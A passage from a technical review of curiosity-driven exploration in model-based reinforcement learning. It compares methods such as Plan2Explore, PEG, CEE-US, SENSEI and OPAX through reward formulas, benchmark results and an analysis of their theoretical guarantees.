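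D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σ (μₖ − μ′)²

K is the number of predictors, μₖ is the prediction of predictor k, and μ′ is the average prediction. For one of the 1,024 numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Five predictions | Average | Squared distances from the average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3, −1 | 1.0 | 1, 1, 0, 4, 4 | 2.5 |

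Both rows have the same average, so the average prediction doesn't indicate which action leads to unfamiliar states. The variance is a hundred times as large in the bottom row.

Sekar and colleagues multiply the disagreement by 10,000, which improved results in some environments. They also tried predicting parts of the latent state instead of the embedding, but the embedding worked best, possibly because predicting so many numbers requires larger networks. The predictors still add little computation, because most of it goes into producing the rollouts with the world model.

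### From information gain to variance

MAX computes expected information gain as the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Sekar and colleagues get from there to the variance in three steps:

1. They treat the five predictors as the agent's whole belief, with equal credibility, and each prediction as a Gaussian with the same fixed noise variance σ².
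2. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance. With σ² fixed, the average entropy of the separate predictions is a constant, so the agent only has to maximise the entropy of the average prediction.
3. The average prediction is a mixture of Gaussians, for which MAX switched to Rényi entropy. Sekar and colleagues instead use the variance of the five means, because the mixture spreads out as the means move apart.

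The last step is a heuristic, but a bound that Joseph and colleagues use in their own derivation shows how the two quantities are related. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the most entropy. The mixture has variance V + σ², where V is the variance of the means with K instead of K − 1 in the denominator. For a single predicted number, this gives

information gain ≤ ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits

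V is 0.02 in the top row of the table and 2 in the bottom row. If σ is 1, the bounds are 0.014 bit and 0.79 bit.

For a single action, a larger variance always means a higher bound, so both rank actions in the same order. Over a whole rollout the rankings can differ, because the agent adds up variances while the bound involves logarithms. One step with V = 8 earns a reward of 8, while two steps with V = 3 earn 6 in total. But the bound is 1.6 bits for the single step and 2 bits for the two steps together, provided those two teach the agent different things. The reward therefore favours a few very uncertain steps over several moderately uncertain ones.

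The fixed noise variance has a drawback too, because the reward stays the same however noisy the outcomes are. Sekar and colleagues point out that where noise varies from place to place, the variance of the predictions measures only what the agent can learn about the average outcome. Suppose one lever always gives 0 and another gives −1 or 1 at random. All five predictors end up predicting 0 for both levers, and the agent never earns a reward for finding out that the second lever is random.

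The predictors also look only one step ahead, from a latent state supplied by a single world model. If that model wrongly predicts that a door leads back to a familiar room, the predictors may still disagree about the door itself, but the rollout then continues through the familiar room and scores nothing for what is actually behind the door. MAX picks a random network for each imagined transition, so its rollouts can follow several different predictions.

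### Learning to explore in imagination

Plan2Explore trains its policy with the method of Dreamer, an agent from *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019). Dreamer starts from latent states computed from real experience. From each one, the policy picks an action and the prior predicts the next latent state, and this repeats for 15 steps. The model doesn't have to generate images, so it can run thousands of rollouts in parallel.

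A second network, the *value network*, estimates how much reward the policy would collect after the rollout ends. In the Plan2Explore tests, each action lasted two environment steps, so 15 imagined actions covered 30 steps of a 1,000-step episode. Without the value network, the agent would ignore almost everything after those steps.

Because the policy, the model and the value network are all neural networks, Dreamer can calculate how a small change in each action would affect the predicted total reward and adjust the policy accordingly. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta did the same for a single step. On 20 control tasks with ordinary task rewards, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million real steps, while the best agent without a world model averaged 786 after 100 million.

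Plan2Explore replaces the task reward with disagreement and repeats this cycle:

1. It trains the world model on all the data so far.
2. It trains the five predictors on the same data.
3. It trains the exploration policy on imagined rollouts, with disagreement as the reward.
4. It acts in the real environment with this policy and adds the new experience to its data.

The third operation addresses over-commitment. Rybkin, Hafner and Pathak (2020) explain in *Plan2Explore*, an article for a wider audience, that training in imagination keeps the exploration policy up to date with the current model, so the agent collects data that are still novel.

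When the agent is given a task, it labels its stored experience with the task's reward function and learns to predict that reward from latent states. It then trains a new policy on imagined rollouts. In the few-shot version, it also acts in the real environment, adds each episode to its data and continues training.

### The two result tables

Sekar and colleagues used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that includes a pendulum, a hopping leg and a running cheetah. The agents saw only images. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and a perfect score is about 1,000 points.

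In the few-shot test, each agent explored for 1 million environment steps without a reward and then practised the task for 150,000. In the zero-shot test, it explored for 3.5 million steps and had no practice. The reference agent, Dreamer, received the task reward throughout, for 1.15 million or 3.5 million steps. Sekar and colleagues ran all the baselines on eight tasks and a smaller set of them on all 20. The middle column below averages their zero-shot scores over the same eight tasks as the few-shot test:

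| Agent | Few-shot, 8 tasks | Zero-shot, same 8 tasks | Zero-shot, all 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer with task reward | 700 | 702 | 695 |
| Plan2Explore | 644 | 637 | 564 |
| Curiosity | 538 | 442 | 489 |
| Retrospective disagreement | 259 | 227 | not run |
| MAX | 210 | 172 | not run |
| Random actions | 155 | 218 | 342 |

Plan2Explore reached 92% of Dreamer's average score with practice and 81% without it. On the hopping task it beat Dreamer in both tests, by 307 to 163 and 433 to 337. Dreamer had access to the reward but no special incentive to explore, so it may have found the hopping motion too rarely to learn it well.

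The first two columns show that, on these tasks, Plan2Explore scored about the same after 1 million steps of exploration and 150,000 steps of practice as it did after 3.5 million steps of exploration alone. Part of the benefit of practice may come from extra computation, because Sekar mentions in a 2020 master's thesis on the same work that the few-shot test used more model training between episodes, for Dreamer as well.

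As in Craftax, Plan2Explore can save real steps only by reusing its exploration across tasks. On a single task, Plan2Explore and Dreamer used the same amount of interaction, and Dreamer scored higher on average because the task reward guided its data collection. For four tasks with the same body, if the few-shot figures held for all of them, four Dreamer agents would need 4.6 million steps in total, while Plan2Explore would need 1.6 million and score slightly lower.

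Sekar and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on the cheetah with four tasks: running forward, running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. They compared Plan2Explore with a Dreamer agent that had collected its data while learning to run forward. Dreamer did well on that task but no better than random exploration on the other three, while Plan2Explore did well on all four. The thesis differs slightly, reporting that the Dreamer agent also learned to run backward and failed only at the flips. In both accounts, data from one narrow task can leave a world model useless for a very different one.

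### Curiosity that plans

The curiosity agent in this comparison also plans. Its reward is the world model's own training loss, a form of prediction error that the agent can compute only after seeing the next real image. Sekar and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict this reward from the latent state, and Dreamer maximised the predicted reward on imagined rollouts. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) uses the same method to apply RND to imagined rollouts.

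Rybkin and colleagues explain that the curiosity agent was adapted because the original has no world model and cannot solve a new task zero-shot. The adaptation makes the comparison fairer but changes what it measures. Both agents look ahead 15 steps with the same kind of model, so the difference between them reflects the value of disagreement as a signal, not the value of planning.

That difference is fairly small. Plan2Explore beat curiosity on 12 of the 20 zero-shot tasks, and it would win at least that many about a quarter of the time if each task were decided by a coin toss. Its average lead was 74 points, but this falls to about 40 without Pendulum Swingup, where it scored 793 against 57. The same task accounts for nearly half of the few-shot lead. Each result rests on only three *seeds* (repeated runs with different random starting conditions), and the tables give no spread around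 the averages.

Plan2Explore's lead over curiosity comes entirely from the eight tasks on which Sekar and colleagues ran every baseline. On the other 12, curiosity averaged 521 and Plan2Explore 515. They picked the eight for features such as sparse rewards, unstable balance and the need to plan far ahead. Random exploration scored 218 on those tasks and 425 on the other 12. One plausible reading is that the choice of signal matters only when an agent is unlikely to find the important states by accident. Random data beat Plan2Explore on four tasks, three of which required the agent to turn or spin an object with a finger.

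The pendulum result does suggest that ensembles can help. MAX, which also rewards ensemble disagreement, scored 749 there without practice, although it failed on most other tasks. But a world model can also provide a good signal without an ensemble. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) rewards the agent for how far a new image moves the latent state from its predicted value, measured as the difference between the model's prior and posterior. This method needs no extra predictors, and it was the best strategy without task rewards in almost every control task tested in the paper.

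### One step against fifteen

Comparing Plan2Explore with the "retrospective disagreement" agent comes closer to testing the value of planning. The agent uses the same world model, ensemble and reward but, according to Sekar's thesis, its imagined rollouts last one step instead of 15. It can therefore evaluate an action that leads just beyond its data but cannot look further ahead. Plan2Explore beat it on all eight tasks in both tests. Without practice, the one-step agent averaged 227, hardly more than random exploration.

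The gap varied greatly between tasks:

| Zero-shot score | Plan2Explore | One-step agent | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 784 | 9 | 1 |
| Pendulum Swingup | 793 | 1 | 17 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 760 | 701 | 516 |
| Walker Walk | 911 | 539 | 766 |

Random data was enough for a decent score on the cartpole (a pole on a cart) and the walker, so planning ahead had less room to improve results on these tasks. The cheetah and the pendulum need long coordinated movements before anything interesting happens, and the one-step agent learned almost nothing useful about them.

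This experiment also addresses the main weakness of the comparison between MAX and JDRX, where the agent without imagined rollouts had far less training. The thesis includes versions of the one-step agent that trained the exploration policy five and fifteen times as much. With fifteen times the training, the one-step agent uses as many imagined steps as Plan2Explore does with its 15-step rollouts. Both versions still did far worse than Plan2Explore, so the amount of training can't explain much of the difference.

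The word "retrospective" is misleading, however, because the one-step agent also calculates disagreement in imagination, for actions it has not taken. This makes it a short-sighted planner rather than a reactive explorer. Its value network could in principle also pass information about distant uncertainty back one step at a time, as Q-learning does with rewards, but this takes many updates, during which the disagreement keeps changing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that long imagined rollouts help an agent that already has a world model, but weaker evidence about how such an agent compares with one that learns from real steps alone.

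Sekar's thesis tests that question more directly. The original agent of Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, which has the disagreement reward but learns its policy only from visited states, collects data. A Dreamer agent then learns the running task from that data. Dreamer ran better when trained on Plan2Explore's data, but the test covers only one task, and the two explorers also differ in their learning algorithms. A similar comparison with prediction error as the reward also favoured planning, on a single seed.

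### MAX as a baseline for images

MAX's low scores are weak evidence against its reward, because Sekar had to rebuild MAX to handle images. The rebuilt version kept the Jensen–Rényi divergence but used small one-step predictors that learned a mean and a variance. Sekar trained its policy in two ways, once with gradients through the world model, as in Plan2Explore, and once by trial and error in imagination, which is closer to the original. Plan2Explore outperformed both.

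The rebuilt MAX scored 0.76 on Cheetah Run in both tests, the same as an agent that has learned nothing. One possible cause is the predicted variances, which can misdirect exploration when the environment has little noise. The result did not hold up in DreamerV3, a newer agent, where plain disagreement gained 19.8% on average and Keller and colleagues measured 18.0% for MAX's reward. The simpler reward is still the better choice if it needs less computation and works as well, but the large gap in the 2020 tables probably reflects the implementation.

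### Beyond simulated bodies

Plan2Explore was much less successful in a world with many objects and long chains of dependent steps. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game in which an agent must gather materials and make tools, and tested exploration without rewards. Plan2Explore scored 2.1%, RND 2.0% and random actions 1.6%. Plan2Explore and RND occasionally collected coal, placed a furnace or made a stone sword, but they performed far worse than agents that learned from the game's rewards.

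Keller and colleagues, who followed Plan2Explore's recipe, found a similar contrast. On the control suite, with joint readings instead of images, agents trained with several of the exploration rewards matched agents trained on the task, without having practised it. In Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter, the best of these agents reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Keller and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the game rather than to the use of images, because exploration from images worked well for a simulated walker. Progress in Craftax depends on combining earlier achievements, and they suspect that the world model's memory is too weak to keep track of them.

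## PEG and CEE-US: reaching uncertain states that lie far away

Imagined rollouts are short, so a planner misses uncertainty beyond their end. Suppose the corridor has 100 rooms, the agent knows the first 60, and every episode starts in room 1. A planner that looks 30 moves ahead finds only rooms where its models agree, so every plan scores 0 and the agent has no reason to head for the unknown rooms. A value network like Plan2Explore's can carry the uncertainty at room 60 back toward room 1, but only slowly.

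PEG ("Planning Exploratory Goals") plans which goal to reach and uses a policy trained to reach goals to get there. CEE-US plans 30 steps ahead but replans from the robot's current state, using models that represent a scene as a collection of objects.

### LEXA's explorer and achiever

PEG builds on LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), an agent designed to reach any goal given as an image (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021, *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*). LEXA trains two policies inside one world model. The *explorer* maximises ensemble disagreement, as in Plan2Explore. The *achiever* learns to reach the situation shown in a goal image, practising on images from the agent's past. The two policies take turns in the real environment, each running half of the episodes.

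To reward the achiever, LEXA needs to measure a state's distance from the goal. Comparing latent states directly works well when the robot's body fills the image. A simulated walker reached 73% of its goal poses with this measure, against 37% when a network estimated the number of steps between two states. In a kitchen with cabinets, switches and a kettle, the step count did better, with 37.5% against 6% for the direct comparison. An arm can return to any position within a few steps, so counting steps puts more weight on the objects.

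No earlier method exceeded 0.3% in the kitchen. Two of them scored 0 even with LEXA's explorer, so good exploration data was not enough without a good way to learn from it. Mendonca and colleagues also found that LEXA needed a separate explorer to discover the harder behaviours in a task with two blocks and two bins.

However, LEXA's explorer starts every episode from the beginning, so a distant frontier stays distant.

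### PEG chooses where exploration should start

In *Planning Goals for Exploration*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023) use both policies in each episode. In the *go* phase, which lasts half the episode, the achiever heads for a goal. In the *explore* phase, the explorer takes over from wherever the agent has ended up. The earlier method Go-Explore introduced this sequence but had no general rule for choosing the goal.

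The obvious rule is to pick a place the agent has rarely visited. Hu and colleagues object that the achiever may be unable to get there, and that a rarely visited place may be a dead end with nothing beyond it. PEG instead scores each goal by where pursuing it would actually leave the agent:

choose the goal g that maximises E[ V(s_T) ]

Here s_T is the state the achiever would be in after T steps of heading for g, and V is the explorer's value network, which estimates how much disagreement the explorer would collect from that state. The world model supplies s_T by simulating the achiever's attempt. Three invented candidates in a maze show the difference:

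| Goal | Value at the goal itself | Where the achiever would end up | Value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room the agent has never entered | 9 | Stuck in a familiar hallway | 1 |
| A rarely visited dead end | 2 | At the dead end | 2 |
| A point inside a wall, past the last known corner | None, since it is unreachable | At the corner | 6 |

PEG can pick a physically impossible goal, such as a point inside a wall. In a maze for a four-legged robot, it chose such goals early in training but stopped as the policy and the world model improved.

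To find a good goal, PEG draws random candidates, simulates one attempt at each, and draws new candidates around the ones that scored best. This search is much smaller than a search over actions because, in the four-legged robot's maze, a goal has 29 numbers, while a full action plan has 2,000 (8 motor commands for each of the go phase's 250 steps). The world model must still predict all 250 steps, and Hu and colleagues name this dependence on long rollouts as a weakness.

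"Planning Goals for Exploration" compares PEG with four other agents built on the same world model. MEGA and Skew-Fit also use go and explore phases but favour rarely visited states as goals. LEXA practises reaching goals drawn at random from past experience, and the Plan2Explore agent runs only the explorer. None of the agents knew the test goals during training. In the hardest task, stacking three blocks with a robot arm, PEG succeeded in about 30% of attempts and the others in close to none. Halfway through training in the maze, PEG had spent about 68,000 steps in the area farthest from the start, compared with about 3,000 for MEGA, the next highest.

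PEG's comparison with Plan2Explore is the most useful one, because the two agents share a model and a disagreement reward but differ in how they spend the first half of each episode. PEG's lead is good evidence that travelling to distant uncertainty saves real steps, at least for the far-off goals that Hu and colleagues chose. But travelling to the wrong place can waste steps. Plan2Explore beat MEGA and Skew-Fit on a walking robot, and it generally beat LEXA.

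Removing or changing parts of PEG in the maze had similar results. The agent never succeeded without an explore phase, and it did poorly when random actions replaced the explorer. It also did worse when it could choose only goals it had already seen, or when it scored each goal by the disagreement along the way to it.

### CEE-US searches again at every step

*Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) introduced CEE-US for robots that handle several objects. Its world model is an ensemble of five *graph neural networks*. Each object is a node in a graph. One small network computes how a pair of objects affect each other, and another combines these effects to predict how each object will move. The model uses the same networks for every object, so what the robot learns by pushing one cube carries over to the others,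 and the number of objects can change without retraining.

The reward for a step is the variance of the five predictions, summed over all the predicted numbers. At each real step, the planner searches for actions with a method called iCEM:

1. It draws 128 random sequences of 30 actions, with noise that varies smoothly over time.
2. It simulates every sequence in all five models and adds up the disagreement along the way.
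3. It keeps the 10 best sequences, draws new ones around them, and repeats this for three rounds in total.
4. The robot carries out the first action, and the search starts again from the new state, reusing some of the best sequences.

This comes to about 57,600 predictions per real step. Replanning is worth the computation because noise soon pushes a real robot off its planned path, as *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* also argues. CEE-US has no value network, so it can switch to a new reward immediately, but it does not account for anything beyond step 30. Sancaktar and colleagues acknowledge that this short horizon limits how complex the robot's behaviour can become.

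In the main experiment, a simulated arm played with four blocks for 600,000 steps, or about 6.5 hours of robot time. It was regularly moving a block after 16,000 steps and lifting blocks after about 60,000. The planner then received reward functions for several tasks and had to solve them zero-shot:

| Task with four blocks | Graph networks | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Move blocks to given positions | 97% | 83% |
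| Flip blocks | 88% | 25% |
| Throw blocks to distant targets | 61% | 32% |
| Build two towers of two | 24% | 1% |
| Build one tower of four | 2% | 0% |

The graph networks also placed six blocks with 96% success, although the robot had played with only four. Towers were much harder, with success falling from 91% for two blocks to 27% for three.

In a simpler world, where a disc pushes objects around on a plane, the object-based graph networks reached 70% after 200,000 real steps, while the ordinary networks reached 8%. After 500,000 steps, both were at about 90%, so the graph networks learned faster but did not improve the final result.

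Sancaktar and colleagues tested whether planning made the play more useful by training the same learning algorithm on data from different explorers. On the task of pushing one object to a target in the disc world, policies trained on CEE-US data succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 20% for data from the planner using ordinary networks. Policies succeeded 6% of the time when the data came from agents that learned an exploration policy from real steps, whether the reward was RND, ICM or one-step disagreement. These agents differ from CEE-US in their learning algorithm as well as in not planning ahead.

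A follow-up paper, *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (Sancaktar, Piater and Martius, 2023), makes a tighter comparison by keeping the planner and the disagreement reward but cutting the exploration horizon to one step. Success at building a tower of three fell from 40% to 0%, and at building two towers of two from 52% to 1%. Success at placing single blocks hardly changed, at 89% against 90%. The longer horizon helped with skills that the robot is unlikely to find by chance in a single step.

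### Why disagreement favours chaos

Disagreement should fade as the models learn, but in a scene full of objects this can take very long. When a block tumbles, a tiny difference in how it lands changes how it moves afterward, so imperfect models keep disagreeing about it. A block resting on another block is easy to predict and soon stops producing a reward. Sancaktar and colleagues observe in the 2023 paper that agents seeking novelty therefore prefer throwing, flipping and poking objects to balancing them. This resembles the noisy television problem, except that the environment need not be random.

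Their remedy, RaIR (Regularity as Intrinsic Reward), also rewards tidy arrangements. It takes the horizontal offset between every pair of objects, rounds it, and counts how often each value occurs. If p(x) is the share of pairs with offset x, the reward is

r = Σ p(x) log p(x)

This is the negative entropy of the offsets, which is highest when they repeat. For three blocks, with logarithms to base 2:

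| Arrangement | Offsets between the three pairs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) | −1.58 |
| Evenly spaced row | (1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) | −0.92 |
| Tower | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 |

The planner then maximises this reward plus 0.1 times the disagreement. Zero-shot success rates, averaged over five runs, were:

| Task | Disagreement only | Regularity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
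| Tower of three | 40% | 64% | 75% |
| Pyramid of five | 14% | 25% | 49% |
| Place six blocks | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| Throw four blocks | 49% | 21% | 32% |

With regularity alone, the robot would build something like a row and then leave the blocks untouched for the rest of the episode, since moving them would lower its reward. Disagreement gave it an incentive to keep moving them. The robot did worse at throwing, which shows that a preference for order helps only if the later tasks reward order. The designers also influenced the result by measuring horizontal offsets, which makes a tower the best possible arrangement.

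The same kind of planner, using the true simulator instead of a learned model, built the tower of three 99% of the time and a pyramid of six 81% of the time, against 18% for the best learned model. Failures at these tasks therefore come mostly from errors in the learned model, and much less from the short horizon.

The 75% for a tower of three isn't directly comparable to PEG's 30%, because the CEE-US planner received a reward function that drew the gripper toward the next block, while PEG was given only the finished arrangement. Without such a reward function, the horizon problem returns at test time, because if only reaching the goal earns a reward and the goal is more than 30 steps away, nearly every plan scores 0. Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, addressed this by learning a value function from 200,000 steps of curious play,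 about two hours of robot time. The planner adds the value of the last state to the score of each short rollout, so the score reflects whether the robot is getting closer to the goal. Planning this way tended to do better than the policy learned alongside the value function.

### SENSEI: asking a model what is interesting

Researchers have to specify a preference for regularity by hand. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) instead took a preference from GPT-4, which has learned from large amounts of human writing and images. They collected images with Plan2Explore and asked GPT-4 which image in each pair was more interesting. A small network learned to score images in line with these answers. The world model then learned to predict the scores from its latent states, so the agent can score situations it has only imagined.

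SENSEI adds predicted interest to ensemble disagreement and changes their weights depending on the agent's state, much like PEG's two phases. In one dungeon game, interest has a weight of 1 and disagreement 0.1 until the agent reaches a state in the top tenth for interest. The weights then change to 0.3 for interest and 1 for disagreement. For example, the agent heads for a key and then tries new things with it.

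SENSEI needed both the interest reward and the disagreement reward. An agent rewarded only for interest often brought the key over to a locked chest and then hovered beside it, because opening the chest would end the episode and stop the reward. Plan2Explore, which uses only disagreement, picked up keys and opened doors less often than SENSEI.

When Sancaktar and colleagues later gave the agents the task of escaping or opening the chest, those that started with SENSEI's world model learned fastest. Those that started with Plan2Explore's world model did not consistently beat learning from scratch. PPO, which has no world model, needed more than 20 million steps to solve one of the tasks reliably, and the paper reports a roughly hundredfold advantage for SENSEI on that task. But SENSEI had already used 500,000 steps to collect the images and another 500,000 to explore. Including those brings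 its total to over 1 million steps, which reduces its advantage over PPO's 20 million to less than twentyfold.

The researchers also compared the methods on a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, buttons and blocks. Over 1 million steps of exploration, Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, and RND moved it around the middle of the desk and hit buttons. SENSEI interacted more with most of the objects. It did about as well when GPT-4 wrote its own description of the scene, so the advantage did not depend on a human telling it what to look for. However, a hand-written rule that detects moving objects helped select the image pairs GPT-4 compared, so the method still used some human knowledge.

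### A gain without planning

In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) let simulated robot arms move in front of a camera without a task, to train a model that compresses and rebuilds images. One agent earned a reward for images that the model rebuilt badly. A second agent, DySCOVER, also earned a reactive reward when a world model predicted the next image's latent state worse than expected. After 10 million steps, DySCOVER's image model had 14.5% lower error on new images. Using the world model's raw prediction error as the extra reward lowered the error by only 6.8%, so correcting for the expected error provided about half of the gain.

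Both agents measured their rewards after acting and learned their policies from real steps with PPO. Zarifis and colleagues did not test a version that searched for prediction errors in imagination. The study is therefore evidence for a better curiosity signal, but it does not show whether planning toward that signal would have taken fewer than 10 million steps.

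## OPAX and SOMBRL: optimism and guarantees

PEG and CEE-US plan toward states where their models are uncertain, and they use those same models to predict how to get there. The predictions are therefore least reliable in the states the agent is trying to reach. If the model wrongly predicts that a door is locked, the agent may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven et al., 2023) addresses this circularity with OPAX, whose planner considers every outcome the data still allow and plans for the most informative one. The paper uses this approach to prove that the agent eventually learns the dynamics, for a much broader class of nonlinear systems than earlier proofs covered.

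### How much a trajectory can teach

A robot cannot jump to an arbitrary state to see what happens there. It has to run a policy for a whole episode and learn from the states it passes through. OPAX therefore scores whole trajectories. After each episode, it fits a model that gives a mean prediction μ of the next state and an epistemic standard deviation s for every state and action. The environment also adds random noise with variance σ².

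The ideal policy would collect the most information about the true dynamics. That quantity is hard to compute, so Sukhija and colleagues maximise an upper bound on it:

information gain ≤ ½ Σ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

The sum runs over all steps of the trajectory and all state dimensions. For a single prediction, this is the bound that connects Plan2Explore's variance reward to information gain. Extending it to a trajectory requires one more inequality, which ignores any correlation between what the agent learns at different steps. The sum therefore counts an uncertain state twice if the agent visits it twice, and the planner can still choose the loops that Shyam and colleagues saw in MAX.

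Three invented transitions show what the formula rewards:

| Transition | Epistemic variance s² | Noise variance σ² | ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.66 bits |
| B | 0.36 | 0.01 | 2.60 bits |
| C | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.50 bits |

B has four times the epistemic variance of A, but its reward is only about one and a half times as large because the logarithm grows slowly at large values. C has the same epistemic variance as B, but its outcomes are so noisy that one observation gives little information. OPAX's proofs assume the same noise everywhere, so the difference between B and C matters only in an extension that Sukhija and colleagues mention.

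OPAX reduced its uncertainty and solved later tasks about as well when its logarithmic reward was replaced with the plain sum of epistemic uncertainties. The two rewards are provably within a constant factor of each other, so the guarantees also hold for the plain sum.

### Planning for the most informative plausible outcome

OPAX takes its planner from *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020), which introduced it for agents that already have a task. The paper starts with a pendulum that is rewarded only near the top and penalized for every push. A planner that averages over its uncertainty leaves the pendulum hanging, because the expected reward from a swing is small and the penalty is certain. The paper's algorithm, H-UCRL, plans as if uncertain predictions will turn out well, and it reliably swings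 the pendulum up.

In OPAX, "well" means informatively. The planner imagines the next state as

next state = μ + β · s · η + noise

Here β sets the width of the range of plausible outcomes, and η contains one number between −1 and 1 for each state dimension. The planner chooses η as if it were extra motor commands, which Curi and colleagues call *hallucinated* controls. An ordinary planning algorithm can then solve the problem over this larger action space.

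A cart at position 0 has never received a hard push. The model predicts that one would move it to position 2, with s = 1.5, so if β = 2, any landing point between −1 and 5 is plausible. The agent knows the track well up to position 4 and hardly at all beyond it. A planner that uses the average prediction puts the cart at 2, so it values the push only for the uncertainty about where the push leads. OPAX can set η = 1, which puts the cart at 5, and also count what the agent might learn there. If the real cart reaches 5, the agent explores new ground. If it lands at 2, the agent has learned what a hard push does, s shrinks, and the next plan no longer assumes that the push can take the cart to 5.

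The proof uses the same reasoning. As long as the true dynamics lie within the plausible range, OPAX's imagined score is at least as high as that of the best policy a planner with perfect knowledge could find. The real trajectory can score lower than the imagined one only by passing through states where the model was uncertain, and the data from those states reduce the uncertainty.

### What the theorems prove

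The main theorem bounds how much information any policy could still gain after N episodes of T steps each. This amount is at most proportional to β · T^1.5 · √(M/N), where M is the largest total epistemic variance that N trajectories could encounter. If β²M grows more slowly than N, the amount shrinks to zero as N increases.

A second theorem bounds M for *Gaussian processes*. These models use a similarity function called a kernel to compare a new state and action with those in the data, and they have an exact formula for their uncertainty. With common kernels, M grows only as a power of the logarithm of N, so the epistemic uncertainty goes to zero at every state and action that some policy can reach within an episode. The theorem also gives a *sample-complexity* bound, a limit on how many episodes the agent needs to bring its uncertainty below a given level.

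The bound is too loose to plan an experiment with. Ignoring the slowly growing terms, halving it takes four times as many episodes. For the widely used RBF kernel, the logarithm's exponent is one more than the total number of state and action dimensions, so it would be 63 for a robot arm with 58 state dimensions and 4 actions. If the noise is not exactly Gaussian but has similarly light tails, the bound also includes β raised to the power T, because small errors can grow exponentially over an episode. With β = 2 and T = 200 steps, the values in OPAX's pendulum runs with neural networks, that factor is about 10⁶⁰.

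Sukhija and colleagues add a guarantee for downstream tasks. After enough exploration, a policy that minimises the cost under the worst plausible dynamics is nearly optimal in the real environment. In their experiments, however, they planned for these tasks using the average prediction.

### What a neural ensemble cannot promise

All these results require *calibration*, meaning that with high probability, the true next state lies within β · s of the average prediction for every state and action and after every episode. A Gaussian process is calibrated if the dynamics are regular enough for its kernel. The proofs also assume smooth dynamics and independent Gaussian noise.

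Neural ensembles have no such guarantee. Curi and colleagues state that neural networks are not calibrated in general, and suggest recalibrating them by adjusting the predicted uncertainty until it matches the errors on known data. This helps in places the agent has visited, but the assumption also covers places it hasn't visited, where there are no errors to compare with. If all five networks wrongly predict that the door is locked, then s is 0, and no value of β makes the range wide enough to include an open door. The optimistic planner can't plan for an open door either, because it multiplies η by s, so optimism doesn't help when the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

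The theorem for general models has a second gap. It is useful only if M grows slowly, and Sukhija and colleagues say that finding a worst-case bound on M is an open problem. They cite experiments by Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta as evidence that disagreement shrinks with data in practice.

More recent proofs use the same assumption. *UBP2* (2026), a planner for agents that learn their reward from preferences, adds bonuses for uncertainty about the dynamics, the reward and the value of later states. Its regret bound assumes calibrated Gaussian processes. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), whose agent can fall back on a safe policy, also assumes a calibrated model in its proof.

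### How much optimism added

Sukhija and colleagues compared OPAX with two planners that pursue uncertainty without optimism. The *mean planner* uses the average prediction throughout a rollout, and the *sampling planner* draws one network from the ensemble at each imagined step, as MAX does. All three agents use the same kind of model and seek uncertainty in the same way, so the comparison is a good test of the planner. The other baselines were random actions and H-UCRL, which explores only for one task.

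The pendulum experiment measured how quickly the model's uncertainty fell across the reachable states, over 10 seeds. With Gaussian processes, all the uncertainty-seeking planners did well and beat random actions. With neural ensembles, OPAX reached slightly lower uncertainty slightly sooner than the other two planners.

They then tested the learned models zero-shot on eight tasks, including swinging up the pendulum, steering a swimmer toward and away from a target, and running a cheetah forward and backward. Again, every uncertainty-seeking planner did much better than random actions, which never solved the car-in-the-valley task. The sampling planner was slightly worse than the others on that task. OPAX did well on every task and matched H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained on. On tasks new to H-UCRL, all the uncertainty-seeking planners beat it by a wide margin. Sekar and colleagues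 saw the same pattern with Dreamer.

The largest system was the simulated arm with four blocks from the CEE-US experiments, which has 58 state dimensions. Over three seeds, OPAX matched the best baselines at placing, throwing and flipping blocks. Two details further weaken this result as evidence for optimism. All the agents used ordinary networks, to save computing time, instead of the graph networks that made CEE-US successful. OPAX also ran in a simplified form that the theorems do not cover, in which the planner picks whichever network's prediction is most useful at each imagined step.

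Optimism about the dynamics added a small gain in one experiment and little or nothing in the others. The cart example suggests a possible reason. The mean planner already values the hard push because its outcome is uncertain, so it will probably try the push soon anyway and discover what lies beyond position 4 an episode or two later than the optimistic planner.

### SOMBRL plans with the average model

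Hallucinated controls also become expensive in large systems. They add one action per state dimension, so a simulated humanoid with 21 motor commands and 67 state dimensions needs a planner that handles 88 actions. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, removed them. SOMBRL (Scalable and Optimistic Model-Based RL) simulates rollouts with the average prediction only and chooses the policy that maximises

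E[ Σ r + λ · ‖s‖ ]

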